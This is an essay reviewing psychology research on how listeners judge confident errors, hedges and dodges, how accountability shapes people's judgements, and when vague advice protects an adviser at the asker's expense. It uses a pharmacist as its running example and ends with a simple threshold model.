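| Neither could have seen the passenger's face | 3.4 | 3.9 | 49% |

The confident witness lost 1.7 points for naming the wrong man, but the unconfident witness lost nothing for naming the same man. Their different degrees of commitment can explain why participants treated them so differently. The distinction between acts and omissions can't, because both witnesses did the same thing.

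The identical twin restored most of the confident witness's credibility by giving him a good excuse for being sure. A small loss remained, which MacCoun and colleagues had not found. In the second experiment, participants marked the confident witness down even though he was right, because security footage revealed that he had been guessing. Listeners apparently object to confidence without a basis, and they usually discover it through an error. Pozzi and Mazzarella describe research by Kneer (2018) that supports this. Participants thought it acceptable to assert something false on good evidence, but not to assert something on poor evidence. A pharmacist who can show that they checked the customer's record should therefore lose less credibility over a wrong answer than one who relied on memory.

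An alternative explanation is that people resent whichever source they relied on, and happen to rely on confident ones. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) tested this. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident sender and an unconfident one. They were more likely to follow the confident sender, but trusted the unconfident one more after the advice turned out to be bad. In two experiments, some participants instead chose between senders who differed in competence. They followed the competent sender, whose advice also turned out to be bad, but this sender lost less trust than the confident sender did. Relying on someone who turns out to be wrong therefore reduces trust, and reduces it further when that person's confidence was the reason for relying on them.

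Pozzi and Mazzarella cite research suggesting that listeners treat a confident posture or gesture as less of a commitment than a confident statement, because its meaning is vaguer. An adviser who looks sure without saying so might therefore gain some of the benefit of confidence and be blamed less if the advice is wrong.

The unconfident witness admitted doubt but still identified a particular man. These results therefore show that listeners forgive a guess when the speaker labels it as one, but they don't cover a witness who dodges the question, for example by saying that memory is complicated.

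### When nobody checks the answer

Many conversations with advisers don't expose errors the way a trial does. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, therefore varied whether people could find out that an adviser was wrong. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. More accurate estimates earned more tickets in a prize lottery. After a first guess, each participant saw advice from someone who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. The adviser might, for example, be "65% confident" that the weight fell in a certain ten-pound range. Participants could then revise their guess.

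The advisers were fictional. Some expressed about 95% confidence on average and others about 30%. For five photographs, an adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. They later rated their adviser on qualities such as competence and reliability, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score.

Confident advisers scored higher than less confident ones when they had been right (4.00 against 3.67) and lower when they had been wrong (2.23 against 2.84). Participants had good reason to judge them harshly, because if the advisers' stated confidence were accurate, one who claimed 95% would be wrong five times in a row only about three times in ten million, while one who claimed 30% would be about one time in six. Because the experiment tested five misses in a row, it is a poor guide to how listeners judge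 a single mistake, and the witness studies are better evidence for that.

Confident advisers who had been wrong lost more of their reputation than hesitant ones who had been wrong, but they didn't lose more influence over participants' estimates. On average, participants moved 84% of the way from their own estimate towards an accurate adviser's recommendation and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate adviser's. The adviser's confidence made no reliable difference to how far they moved.

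The second study, with 377 participants, varied the feedback. When people learned for free whether the adviser had been right, confident but inaccurate advisers again scored lowest. When they didn't learn this, confident advisers scored higher than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20), whether or not the advice was accurate. Participants also moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's recommendation, but only 60% towards an unconfident one's.

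A third group could buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket, when a photograph could earn at most two. Only 44% ever did: 35% of people with a confident adviser and 53% of those with an unconfident one. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice as much influence as unconfident ones. Among buyers, the two had equal influence. Sah and colleagues caution that participants chose whether to buy, so buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways. But advisers were assigned at random, so the difference in checking can be attributed to the adviser's confidence. Confidence therefore makes people less likely to discover that advice was wrong, as well as more likely to follow it.

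Outside the laboratory, some errors are also easier to discover than others. A pharmacist who wrongly tells a customer that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin may hear about it if the customer has a bleed. But one who wrongly says that paracetamol and ibuprofen react with each other will probably never hear anything, because the customer takes only one of them and stays in more pain than necessary without knowing why. Both errors are confident, but the needless warning is unlikely to damage the pharmacist's credibility.

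### Do listeners dislike uncertainty or unsure advisers?

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that the common assumption among advisers that people want certainty is mostly wrong. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many of whom predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games. The advice was always good because it came from betting markets, but its wording varied. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. Planners who use population projections do usually look for one number per year, according to the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice, but they do dislike advisors who are uncertain* (2022), by an economist who produces such projections for local councils.

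| Wording of the advice | Rating compared with "The Cubs will win" |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" | Worse |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | About the same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No worse |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Better |

Participants also did not object to a range, such as a forecast that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points in total. In a later study, participants chose between an adviser who made a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate percentage. The adviser who gave the percentage was preferred by 82.4% of participants when that adviser came second and by 83.8% when that adviser came first.

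Listeners seem to dislike signs that an adviser lacks knowledge, such as "I am not sure", but accept that some things are hard to predict, as when an adviser gives a team a "57%" chance of winning a game. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) calls "probably" the one exception among the uncertain wordings. The word may do badly because it could mean anything from 55% to 95%, so listeners can't tell how much the adviser knows.

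People also act on uncertain advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran another 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who made their own forecasts and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. In most of the studies, they then chose which forecast to submit for a possible bonus. One group saw only a best guess, such as that two football teams would score 45 points between them. Another group was also told there was a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In all but one study, participants were more inclined to use the advice when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a forecaster who admits the future is uncertain seems more believable, and that a range helps people see when their own guess is far off.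 They also cite Joslyn and LeClerc (2016), who found that people trusted climate projections more when scientists included a 90% range.

These results may not carry over to questions that have a settled answer. People know that games are unpredictable, so a flat prediction can look foolish, but a pharmacist who gave a 57% chance that paracetamol and ibuprofen are safe together would probably not impress anyone. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that the listener matters as well as the subject. They gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise. High scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and preferred moderately confident forecasters, unless the context suggested that the outcome was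 fairly certain.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence. Variation suggests that a forecaster can tell easy questions from hard ones, so an adviser who hedges every answer the same way may seem less expert. The finding also fits the case of the unconfident witness, who was sure about the weather but unsure about the passenger.

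Participants in the sports studies gave their ratings before the games, so the ratings show how people judge an uncertain answer when they hear it, not after the less likely team wins. The studies therefore can't show whether a percentage protects a forecaster better than a word like "unlikely" after the unlikely event happens. Gaertig and Simmons also didn't test a hedge that gives no information. "57%" gives the listener odds to act on, and "between 197 and 217 points" can turn out to be false. The wordings closest to a vague non-answer were "I am not sure" and "probably", and those were the ones participants rated lower.

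### When do listeners notice a dodge?

An adviser who wants to avoid committing without sounding unsure can give a fluent answer to a different question. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) examined this tactic in four studies. Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* (2012) describes one design. The researchers recorded a speaker answering a question about universal healthcare, then paired the same recording with the original question, one about illegal drug use and one about the war on terror. Separate groups watched each version and judged how truthful the speaker was.

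When the speaker answered a question similar to the one asked, listeners could miss the switch, and they then rated the speaker no worse. They did notice when a speaker answered a question about terrorism by talking about healthcare. In an article for The Jury Expert, Rogers and Norton report that listeners judged this speaker untrustworthy, dishonest and unlikable. Calling someone dishonest is a moral criticism, so listeners who notice a dodge evidently treat it as more than a failure to answer. This reaction is closer to blame than the credibility scores in the witness experiments are.

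Rogers and Norton think dodges succeed because listeners assume that a speaker will try to answer the question, as most speakers do, and concentrate on whether they like and trust the person. In their second study, listeners who were guided to look out for dodges rated the speakers more negatively. In the third, listeners rated a speaker who answered a similar question fluently above one who answered the actual question but stumbled over the words. Gaertig and Simmons' participants likewise marked down good advice that began with "I am not sure".

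A dodge changes the subject, while an empty hedge stays on it. The speaker's claims about healthcare could be false, but their truth doesn't depend on the facts about drugs, so they are a non-answer to the drugs question. An empty hedge such as "That depends on a number of factors" sounds like the start of a reply about painkillers, and a listener who checks only for the right topic might accept it. However, Rogers and Norton's participants were watching someone else's exchange and had no stake in the answer. A customer at the counter with a packet of ibuprofen wants a yes or a no, and is more likely to notice not getting one.

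Listeners can therefore judge both kinds of failure harshly, but only once they notice them. To catch a false answer, they have to check it against the facts, which may take months, cost money or never happen. They could catch a dodge immediately by comparing the reply with the question, but they often don't. None of these experiments had participants compare a confident error with a vague non-answer and say which speaker deserved more blame, so they can't show which failure people condemn more when they notice both.

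An adviser might expect vagueness to be safer because later events can expose a confident error long after everyone accepted it, as when a customer who took the pharmacist's word ends up in hospital. Events don't contradict an empty hedge in the same way, so if the customer doesn't notice it at the counter, it may never come up again. Vagueness protects the adviser less when a record exists and someone has a reason to read it. A lawyer with a transcript can compare each reply with its question, which Rogers and Norton's listeners rarely did until prompted.

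## Does having to justify a judgement make people vaguer?

Having to justify a judgement doesn't usually make people vaguer, though many assume it does. In experiments, people who expect to defend a judgement more often think harder about the evidence than retreat to a noncommittal answer. When the evidence clearly points one way, they commit themselves at least as firmly as people who answer anonymously. They do become evasive in some circumstances, especially when a decision could make them responsible for harm and they can postpone it or hand it to someone else.

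Researchers usually create accountability by telling participants beforehand that they will have to explain their answers to someone, often on tape. This puts only mild pressure on participants, who risk a few awkward minutes with a stranger rather than the lawsuit a pharmacist could face for giving dangerous advice. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how accountability changes people's thinking than of how far people would go to avoid serious blame.

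### Does it matter what the audience thinks?

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Each of them learned that this person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative, or learned nothing about the person's views.

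Half of the participants wrote down their private thoughts about the policies before rating them, and the other half gave their ratings first. The ratings ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal attitudes.

The researchers also had coders score the written thoughts for complexity, again from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. Someone who was "of two minds", because some crimes are disgusting but courts can execute an innocent person, scored 3. Someone scored 5 for comparing the viewpoints of victims and criminals, then supporting the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was beyond doubt.

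| Expected audience | Attitude (thoughts written first) | Complexity (thoughts written first) | Attitude (ratings given first) | Complexity (ratings given first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 4.67 | 1.47 |

People who knew their audience's views moved towards those views if they wrote down their thoughts before giving their ratings. Tetlock and colleagues had expected this shift to be a quick, almost automatic way of avoiding disagreement. But it disappeared among people who gave their ratings first, so it seems to have required some thought. Participants may have imagined how their audience saw each policy and partly persuaded themselves.

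This kind of conformity doesn't make an answer vague. People facing a liberal partner expressed more definite views than people who answered anonymously. A pharmacist who senses that a customer wants permission to take ibuprofen might give a clear "yes", which would be a confident error if the customer takes warfarin.

People who didn't know the audience's views could not conform to them. Instead, their thoughts became more complex, as if they were trying to anticipate the other person's objections, which Tetlock and colleagues call preemptive self-criticism. Their average attitude was 4.68, close to the 4.80 of people who answered anonymously. It would have been 4.0 if they had all moved to the middle of the scale to avoid a sharp disagreement, a less effortful response that Tetlock and colleagues had also considered.

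The complexity scores are weaker evidence against fence-sitting than the attitude ratings. The participant who scored 5 took a definite position with stated conditions, but the one who scored 3 took no position. An average of about 2 therefore can't show whether people were working towards a considered view or becoming undecided.

Accountability had the opposite effect on people who had already rated the policies. Their thoughts were simpler than those of people who also rated first but answered anonymously, and they concentrated on reasons why they were right, which Tetlock and colleagues call defensive bolstering. Rating first had this effect only on accountable participants; anonymous participants' thoughts were about as complex whether they wrote them before or after rating.

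Whether an adviser learns about a review before or after answering could therefore matter as much as whether there is a review at all. A pharmacist who expects a manager to review an answer has a reason to look for mistakes before giving it. One who learns of the review only after telling a customer that ibuprofen is safe has a reason to defend that answer. Neither reaction makes the pharmacist vaguer, but defending the answer makes an error harder to correct.

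### Why irrelevant facts make predictions milder

People who have to justify their judgements sometimes give more moderate answers. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, tested two explanations for this. Accountability might turn people into "fence-sitters" who avoid any extreme prediction because it would be hard to defend, or it might make them use all the information they have, including information that should not affect the answer.

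The second explanation draws on the dilution effect, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley had demonstrated in 1981. People who hear that a student studies only three hours a week predict poor grades. If they also hear how many plants the student keeps, an irrelevant detail, they predict grades closer to the average. This may be because people judge how closely the student resembles their idea of someone with poor grades, and each extra detail weakens the resemblance.

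Tetlock and Boettger gave 160 undergraduates a description of Robert, a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grade point average. The students also read about David, a psychotherapy patient, and rated from 1 to 11 how likely it was that he abused children. Some descriptions contained only relevant facts. Others added irrelevant facts, for example that Robert was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. At least 80% of a separate group of students had rated each of these irrelevant facts as useless for the prediction. Further versions added relevant facts that supported the original evidence or conflicted with it.

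Half of the participants answered confidentially. The rest learned before reading anything that researchers would interview them about the information they had used, and signed a form allowing the interview to be taped. The table shows how far the average prediction was from the neutral answer, which was a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and a rating of 6 for David.

| Facts in the description | Robert, confidential | Robert, accountable | David, confidential | David, accountable |
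|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Conflicting facts added | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Irrelevant facts made everyone's predictions less extreme, but they affected accountable participants far more. Suppose Robert studied 31 hours a week. Given only that fact, both groups would have predicted a grade average of about 3.6. After also reading about his cheerfulness and his tennis, participants who answered confidentially would have predicted about 3.3, and accountable participants about 3.1, barely above an ordinary student's average.

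With only relevant facts, accountable participants made predictions as extreme as anyone else's. With additional supporting facts, their predictions were more extreme, by a full point in David's case. If accountable people were fence-sitters, their predictions should have been milder in every row of the table. Saying that a man is very likely to be a child abuser is not a safe answer to defend in an interview. The instructions told participants to give the neutral answer if they felt they had no useful information, but accountable participants didn't use this easy way to avoid committing themselves when the evidence was clear.

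Each average comes from only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The small gap for Robert when supporting facts were added (0.78 against 0.67) would be weak evidence without the larger gap for David. But the pattern was similar for two very different predictions, and a general fear of extreme answers does not easily explain it.

The participants' notes show how irrelevant facts influenced their predictions. One accountable participant read that Robert's longest relationship had lasted two months, took this as a sign of emotional instability and concluded that he would do badly at college. Another decided that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. A third inferred from his occasional tennis that he had plenty of energy and would do well. When a description included irrelevant facts, participants who wrote more complex notes about it made milder predictions in both scenarios.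 But differences in complexity explained only part of the effect of accountability.

Accountable participants were slightly less confident in their predictions about both Robert and David, which does fit the idea that accountability makes people more cautious in general. But they still made firm predictions when the evidence supported them, so their lower confidence may have reflected a more realistic view of how hard it is to predict grades or abuse from a few sentences.

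It is also debatable whether the participants were making a mistake. Tetlock and Boettger point out that in ordinary conversation people mention things because they are relevant. A participant could reasonably assume that the researchers had included Robert's tennis for a reason, especially when they were going to ask what information the participant had used. Similarly, a customer who mentions a recent holiday while asking about painkillers seems to be suggesting that it matters, and a conscientious pharmacist may hesitate over a question that would otherwise be easy.

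A diluted prediction can still turn out to be false, so it is not a vague non-answer. The remedy for mild answers also depends on their cause. A more forgiving employer might help a pharmacist who gives mild answers for fear of blame. If the pharmacist is instead weighing a lot of irrelevant detail, a form that asks only about medicines, allergies and existing illnesses would be more useful.

### What accountability improves

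Considering more information can also prevent confident errors. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants real people's answers to 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to other items. Participants who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate and better calibrated. More complex thinking appeared to account for both improvements.

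Tetlock and colleagues cite evidence that accountability reduces overconfidence, whereas making a judgement more important can increase it, so the benefit doesn't come simply from taking a task more seriously. In another experiment they describe, accountability made people less likely to cling to first impressions that later evidence contradicted.

Tetlock and Kim's participants became less overconfident for much the same reason that Tetlock and Boettger's became underconfident. People who consider several interpretations of the evidence tend to become less sure of any one of them. This improves their judgement when they started out too sure and the additional information is useful, but worsens it when one fact should settle the question. For example, knowing that a customer takes warfarin should settle whether ibuprofen is safe for them, because no reassuring detail about the customer offsets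 the risk of combining the two drugs.

Accountability can raise confidence as well as lower it. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied advertising staff who made predictions using market research and their own judgement. Accountability made them more confident. It also made research and account staff rely more on the market research, while creative staff relied on it less. Perhaps each group favoured the kind of evidence its colleagues respected.

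Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review of the wider literature, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, supports this mixed picture. It examines when accountability reduces biases, has no effect or makes them worse, and whether it changes how people think or only what they say they think. The experiments on Robert and on the four policies suggest that it can change both, because people's private notes changed as well as the answers they expected to defend.

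Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on people's decisions and behaviour, but warned that laboratory results don't always carry over to public administration. The most frequent effect was that people took longer to decide. The extra time could mean careful thought or procrastination, so it doesn't show whether people were evading the question.

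For a long time, the research also came from a small group of people. Hall (2015) describes a 1998 review of work in management and psychology that found fewer than 50 references to accountability, about half of them by five researchers and their colleagues. Tetlock was an author of most of the experiments described here, so the later work by other teams is valuable.

### When people delay, pass the buck or make excuses

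The best evidence for evasion comes from a decision that could harm people. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked participants how acceptable a drug was for the American market if it would help some patients but harm others through side effects. Participants were especially unwilling to accept this risk when they felt accountable for the decision and the drug was not yet on sale. When the risk was moderate or high, accountable participants were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more lives than it took.

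The researchers think two motives reinforced each other. People generally weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and accountable people also want to avoid blame. Someone who approves a new drug can expect complaints from the patients it harms. Patients who die without the drug would have died anyway if nobody had considered it, and their families may never learn that it could have helped. This resembles the omission bias that Ritov and Baron found in parents deciding about a vaccine, but accountable people also worry that others will judge their decision.

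The same accountable participants also thought about the problem in more complex ways. So people can think carefully about a question and still evade it, and someone who sees every side may use that as a reason not to answer.

Of the behaviours in these experiments, handing the decision to someone else most resembles a vague non-answer. A pharmacist who doesn't know whether two drugs are safe together gives good advice by telling the customer to ask their doctor, but one who does know and says the same thing shifts the risk of being wrong to the doctor and makes the customer wait for an appointment.

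Several differences could explain why participants evaded the decision about the drug but not the prediction about Robert. A wrong guess about Robert's grades hurt nobody, while approving the drug meant that some patients would suffer. The drug decision also had an obvious default, to leave things as they were. Participants judging Robert had to give a number, so they couldn't delay the question or pass it to someone else. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference mattered most.

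People may also turn to evasion when they must answer to audiences that want opposite things. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000) contrasted the demanding response of looking for a complex compromise with the easier options of passing the buck, delaying the decision or getting out of the situation. A pharmacist whose manager wants short queues and whose regulator wants thorough checks faces a similar conflict, and saying "see your doctor" would end the conversation without openly defying either.

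Someone who commits to an answer and turns out to be wrong can still make an excuse. Markman and Tetlock (2000), in *'I couldn't have known'*, had 163 students imagine investing $10,000 in one of three car companies. Some expected to explain their decision in a five-to-ten-minute interview, while others answered confidentially. Each student then learned that the investment had gained or lost $2,000 and read about an event that had hurt the chosen company, such as turmoil among its managers. Half the students had seen a forecast of this event before investing.

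The researchers counted statements such as "I couldn't have known" and "If I had been given more information". The averages per student were:

| | Event had been forecast | Event had not been forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Accountable | 0.30 | 1.60 |

Accountable students made the most excuses when the event was a surprise and the fewest when they had expected it. They had a reason to make excuses because they were accountable, and the surprise made an excuse plausible. The pattern did not differ measurably between students who had made money and those who had lost it.

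It would make sense for people to give more definite answers when they expect to have an excuse for being wrong. For example, a pharmacist who has checked the customer's record can give a clear answer, because if the record turns out to be incomplete, the pharmacist can honestly say so. Markman and Tetlock did not test whether people behave this way.

The evidence so far suggests that accountable people are most likely to evade a question under these conditions:

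- A definite answer could harm people who would know whom to blame.
- Doing nothing looks normal, so its victims are harder to notice.
- The person can delay, refer the question or leave.
- The people who will judge the answer want different things.

The drug experiment met all of the first three conditions. Much professional advice does too, so the results about Robert's grades shouldn't reassure anyone too much about doctors or pharmacists.

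### Should advisers answer for their reasoning or their results?

Much also depends on what people have to justify. An employer using process accountability would ask whether a pharmacist had checked the customer's record, while one using outcome accountability would ask only whether the advice had proved right.

Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability. In their review *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report that process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly, state better-calibrated probabilities and give up failing projects more readily. People under outcome accountability know they must be right but get no guidance on how to be right. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who ran one of the main experiments in 1996, compared this to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

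Process accountability may also be less frightening, because people expect to be safe if they can defend their method. This matters most when chance strongly affects the result. For example, a customer can suffer a rare reaction even if the pharmacist asked every sensible question.

The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. *What I do or how I do it* (2021) describes the experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, in which participants selected jurors for a fictional court case. Those under process accountability used more of the available information, but this was linked to better choices only when the information was relevant. When it was irrelevant, they ran the same risk as the people who read about Robert's tennis. De Langhe and colleagues later found that process accountability helped with problems that needed careful analysis, while outcome accountability helped when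 people did better by relying on an overall impression.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory comparisons were fair. Researchers often invited people under process accountability to an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which may have made them feel respected. People under outcome accountability sometimes got no interview, only a bonus for good results. Participants also usually did not know which procedures the researchers would approve of, so they had to think about what they could defend. But employees often know which procedure their manager prefers and can follow it.

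### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of accountability over a much longer period. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 participants estimated the probability of world events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile before a certain date. They could revise their estimates until the outcome was known.

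The researchers trained the forecasters and assigned them at random to outcome, process or hybrid accountability. The outcome group received scores for accuracy. The process group received scores based partly on diligence, such as how often they updated their forecasts and how many links they included, and partly on how useful other forecasters found their explanations. The hybrid group received both scores, with equal weight.

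Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version described earlier. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" to yes-or-no questions scores 0.50. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome accountability group's average scored best at 0.28, followed by hybrid at 0.30 and process at 0.33. The gap widened with time, more clearly over the life of each question than between early and late questions.

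In a separate comparison, forecasters with no accountability scored 0.41, while those accountable for outcomes scored 0.28. This is weaker evidence that accountability itself helps, because the groups were not well matched and the forecasters with no accountability received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, since trained and untrained forecasters did about equally well when accountable for outcomes.

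The tournament results may differ from the laboratory results partly because forecasters saw dozens of outcomes and could learn which methods work. Participants in a single laboratory session don't get that chance. The explanations people wrote under process accountability were, however, more useful to others trying to improve their own forecasts.

The scoring rule may be just as important. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, forecasters could expect a worse score if they retreated to 50% when they knew better. They also answered many questions, so one unlucky result could not ruin their record. An adviser whose employer reacts only to disasters is also under outcome accountability, but gets no reward for a hundred clear, correct answers and may lose the job over one confident error. The tournament results are therefore not evidence that blaming people for their mistakes makes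 them more accurate.

### Excuses, risks and ways to cheat

Each kind of accountability allows its own excuses. Someone under process accountability can say they did everything "by the book", even if the procedure was wrong. As Patil and colleagues explain, following standard practice protects people whether the result is good or bad, so they may keep following it after it has stopped working.

People who are held accountable for outcomes have to explain away the result itself. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list some common ways of doing this. Forecasters may call an error "almost right" or "just off on timing", or blame an event that nobody could have predicted. They may also argue that they made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger is better than overlooking it. A pharmacist who wrongly told a customer not to combine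 paracetamol and ibuprofen could use that argument.

Researchers disagree about which kind of accountability encourages people to take risks. Patil and colleagues expect outcome accountability to encourage new methods, because people are free to use whatever works, and they expect process accountability to encourage obedience. They cite an experiment in which people accountable for accuracy were less willing to use a rule the experimenters had given them and looked for something better. *What I do or how I do it* reports nearly the opposite, based on two surveys of employees and a laboratory experiment.

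In that experiment, business students ran a virtual lemonade stand for twenty rounds. A letter from the previous manager described settings that earned a reliable profit, but the manager had never tried another location, so moving the stand could raise or lower profits. Across the three studies, process accountability was associated with more exploration of new methods and outcome accountability with less. The evidence on outcome accountability was less consistent, because the first survey, of 361 employees, found no reliable connection.

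The two views are easier to reconcile if they describe different situations, one where people know what their judges consider good practice and one where they don't. The lemonade sellers had to explain their strategy but had no approved strategy to copy, so they could reasonably defend trying something new. Where an official procedure exists, process accountability gives people a reason to stick to it. Outcome accountability can likewise make people bold if they expect rewards for exceptional success, or cautious if they mainly fear failure. Tetlock and Mellers warn that forecasters who fear failure may stay close to the consensus, because their employer can't fire everybody.

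Both systems are open to cheating. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company. Forecasters can improve their accuracy scores by taking on more easy questions, and they can withhold information from competing colleagues.

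Under process accountability, employees can fill in the required forms without doing the thinking the forms are supposed to record, or spend their effort on convincing a manager that their methods are rigorous. This is why people tend to prefer outcome accountability for those they distrust. In research that Patil and colleagues describe, liberal managers wanted strict outcome accountability for company personnel managers, while conservative managers wanted it for public school teachers. When told that teachers had found ways to adjust test scores, liberals tended to blame the testing system and conservatives tended to blame the teachers. The two sides swapped positions when told that company managers had manipulated figures on minority staff.

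People can game either system with vague non-answers. If an employer counts only wrong answers, a pharmacist can keep a perfect record by answering the easy questions and sending everyone else to a doctor. If the employer checks only whether the pharmacist mentioned the risks, the pharmacist can read out every warning on the leaflet without helping the customer decide whether to take the tablet. The employer would notice neither problem without also counting the customers who left without an answer.

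## When does hedging pay the adviser and cost the person asking?

Hedging helps the adviser and hurts the asker when the adviser is sure enough of an answer for the asker to benefit from hearing it, but not sure enough to risk the blame for being wrong. Confident errors often do more harm than non-answers and so deserve more blame. Blame therefore distorts advice only when the extra blame for a confident error exceeds the extra harm. Intelligence analysts, earthquake officials and doctors all seem to protect themselves from blame, but not always by being vague. Officials who expect punishment for failing to warn may warn too often.

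### How sure should an adviser be before answering?

Suppose a right answer is worth *V* to the asker, a wrong answer costs *L* and a non-answer costs *N*. If the adviser's chance of being right is *p*, an answer is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* to the asker on average, and a non-answer is worth −*N*. Answering is better when:

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > −*N*

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p*(*V* + *L*) > *L* − *N*, so the adviser should answer when:

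*p* > (*L* − *N*) / (*V* + *L*)

For a customer asking a pharmacist about two medicines, *V* might be 1, *L* might be 4 and *N* might be 0.5. The threshold is then (4 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.70, so the customer is better off with an answer if the pharmacist is more than 70% sure.

The pharmacist's gains and losses differ from the customer's. A right answer might earn a little credit, a gain of 0.5. A wrong one might bring a complaint or a lawsuit, a loss of 12. A non-answer might bring only a disappointed look, a loss of 0.05. With these figures, the pharmacist's confidence threshold for answering is 11.95 ÷ 12.5, or about 0.96. A pharmacist who is between 70% and 96% sure would therefore help the customer by answering but do better personally by hedging.

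Suppose, for illustration, that the pharmacist gets 1,000 questions and is 90% sure of the answer to each.

| | Answer every question | Answer none |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the askers | 900 × 1 − 100 × 4 = +500 | 1,000 × −0.5 = −500 |
| Total for the adviser | 900 × 0.5 − 100 × 12 = −750 | 1,000 × −0.05 = −50 |

By answering nothing, the pharmacist avoids 700 points of blame and costs the customers 1,000 points of benefit.

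Whether an answer is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than a non-answer, compared with how much better a right answer is. That ratio is 3.5 to 1.5 for the customer, so an answer is worthwhile at odds of about 2 to 1, but it is 11.95 to 0.55 for the pharmacist, who needs odds of nearly 22 to 1. The size of the blame doesn't matter by itself. If the pharmacist's credit and blame were each half of what the customer gained or lost, the threshold would still be 0.70.

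An employer could persuade this pharmacist to answer at 90% confidence by changing any one of the three figures:

- Cut the blame for a wrong answer from 12 to less than 5.
- Raise the credit for a right answer from 0.5 to about 1.3.
- Raise the blame for a non-answer from 0.05 to more than 0.75.

The last change may be the easiest, because an employer can't stop customers from suing but can keep a record of those who leave without an answer. The blame for a non-answer would still be only a sixteenth of the blame for an error. But an employer can set it too high. If the pharmacist's blame for a non-answer were 5, the threshold would fall to 0.56, and customers would start getting answers too unreliable to be worth having.

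Employers also have reasons to increase the blame for errors. In a standard economic model that Tetlock and Mellers discuss, an employee's results depend partly on effort and partly on luck, and the more luck matters, the more employees prefer a fixed salary to a bonus for good results. But as luck matters more, a government may also find it more attractive to pass responsibility for mistakes to its intelligence agencies, which can pass it down to individual analysts. Analysts can limit their blame for bad luck by committing to less.

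### A calibrated answer as a third option

The pharmacist can also say "Yes, I'm about 90% sure", which lets each customer apply a personal threshold. Someone who would lose 4 from a wrong answer can go ahead, because 90% is above their threshold of 70%. Someone with a serious kidney disease might lose 20, which raises the threshold to 93%, and should ask a doctor. A pharmacist who gives only flat answers has to guess which kind of customer is asking. Stating the doubt may also reduce the harm from an error, because the customer is more likely to watch for side effects.

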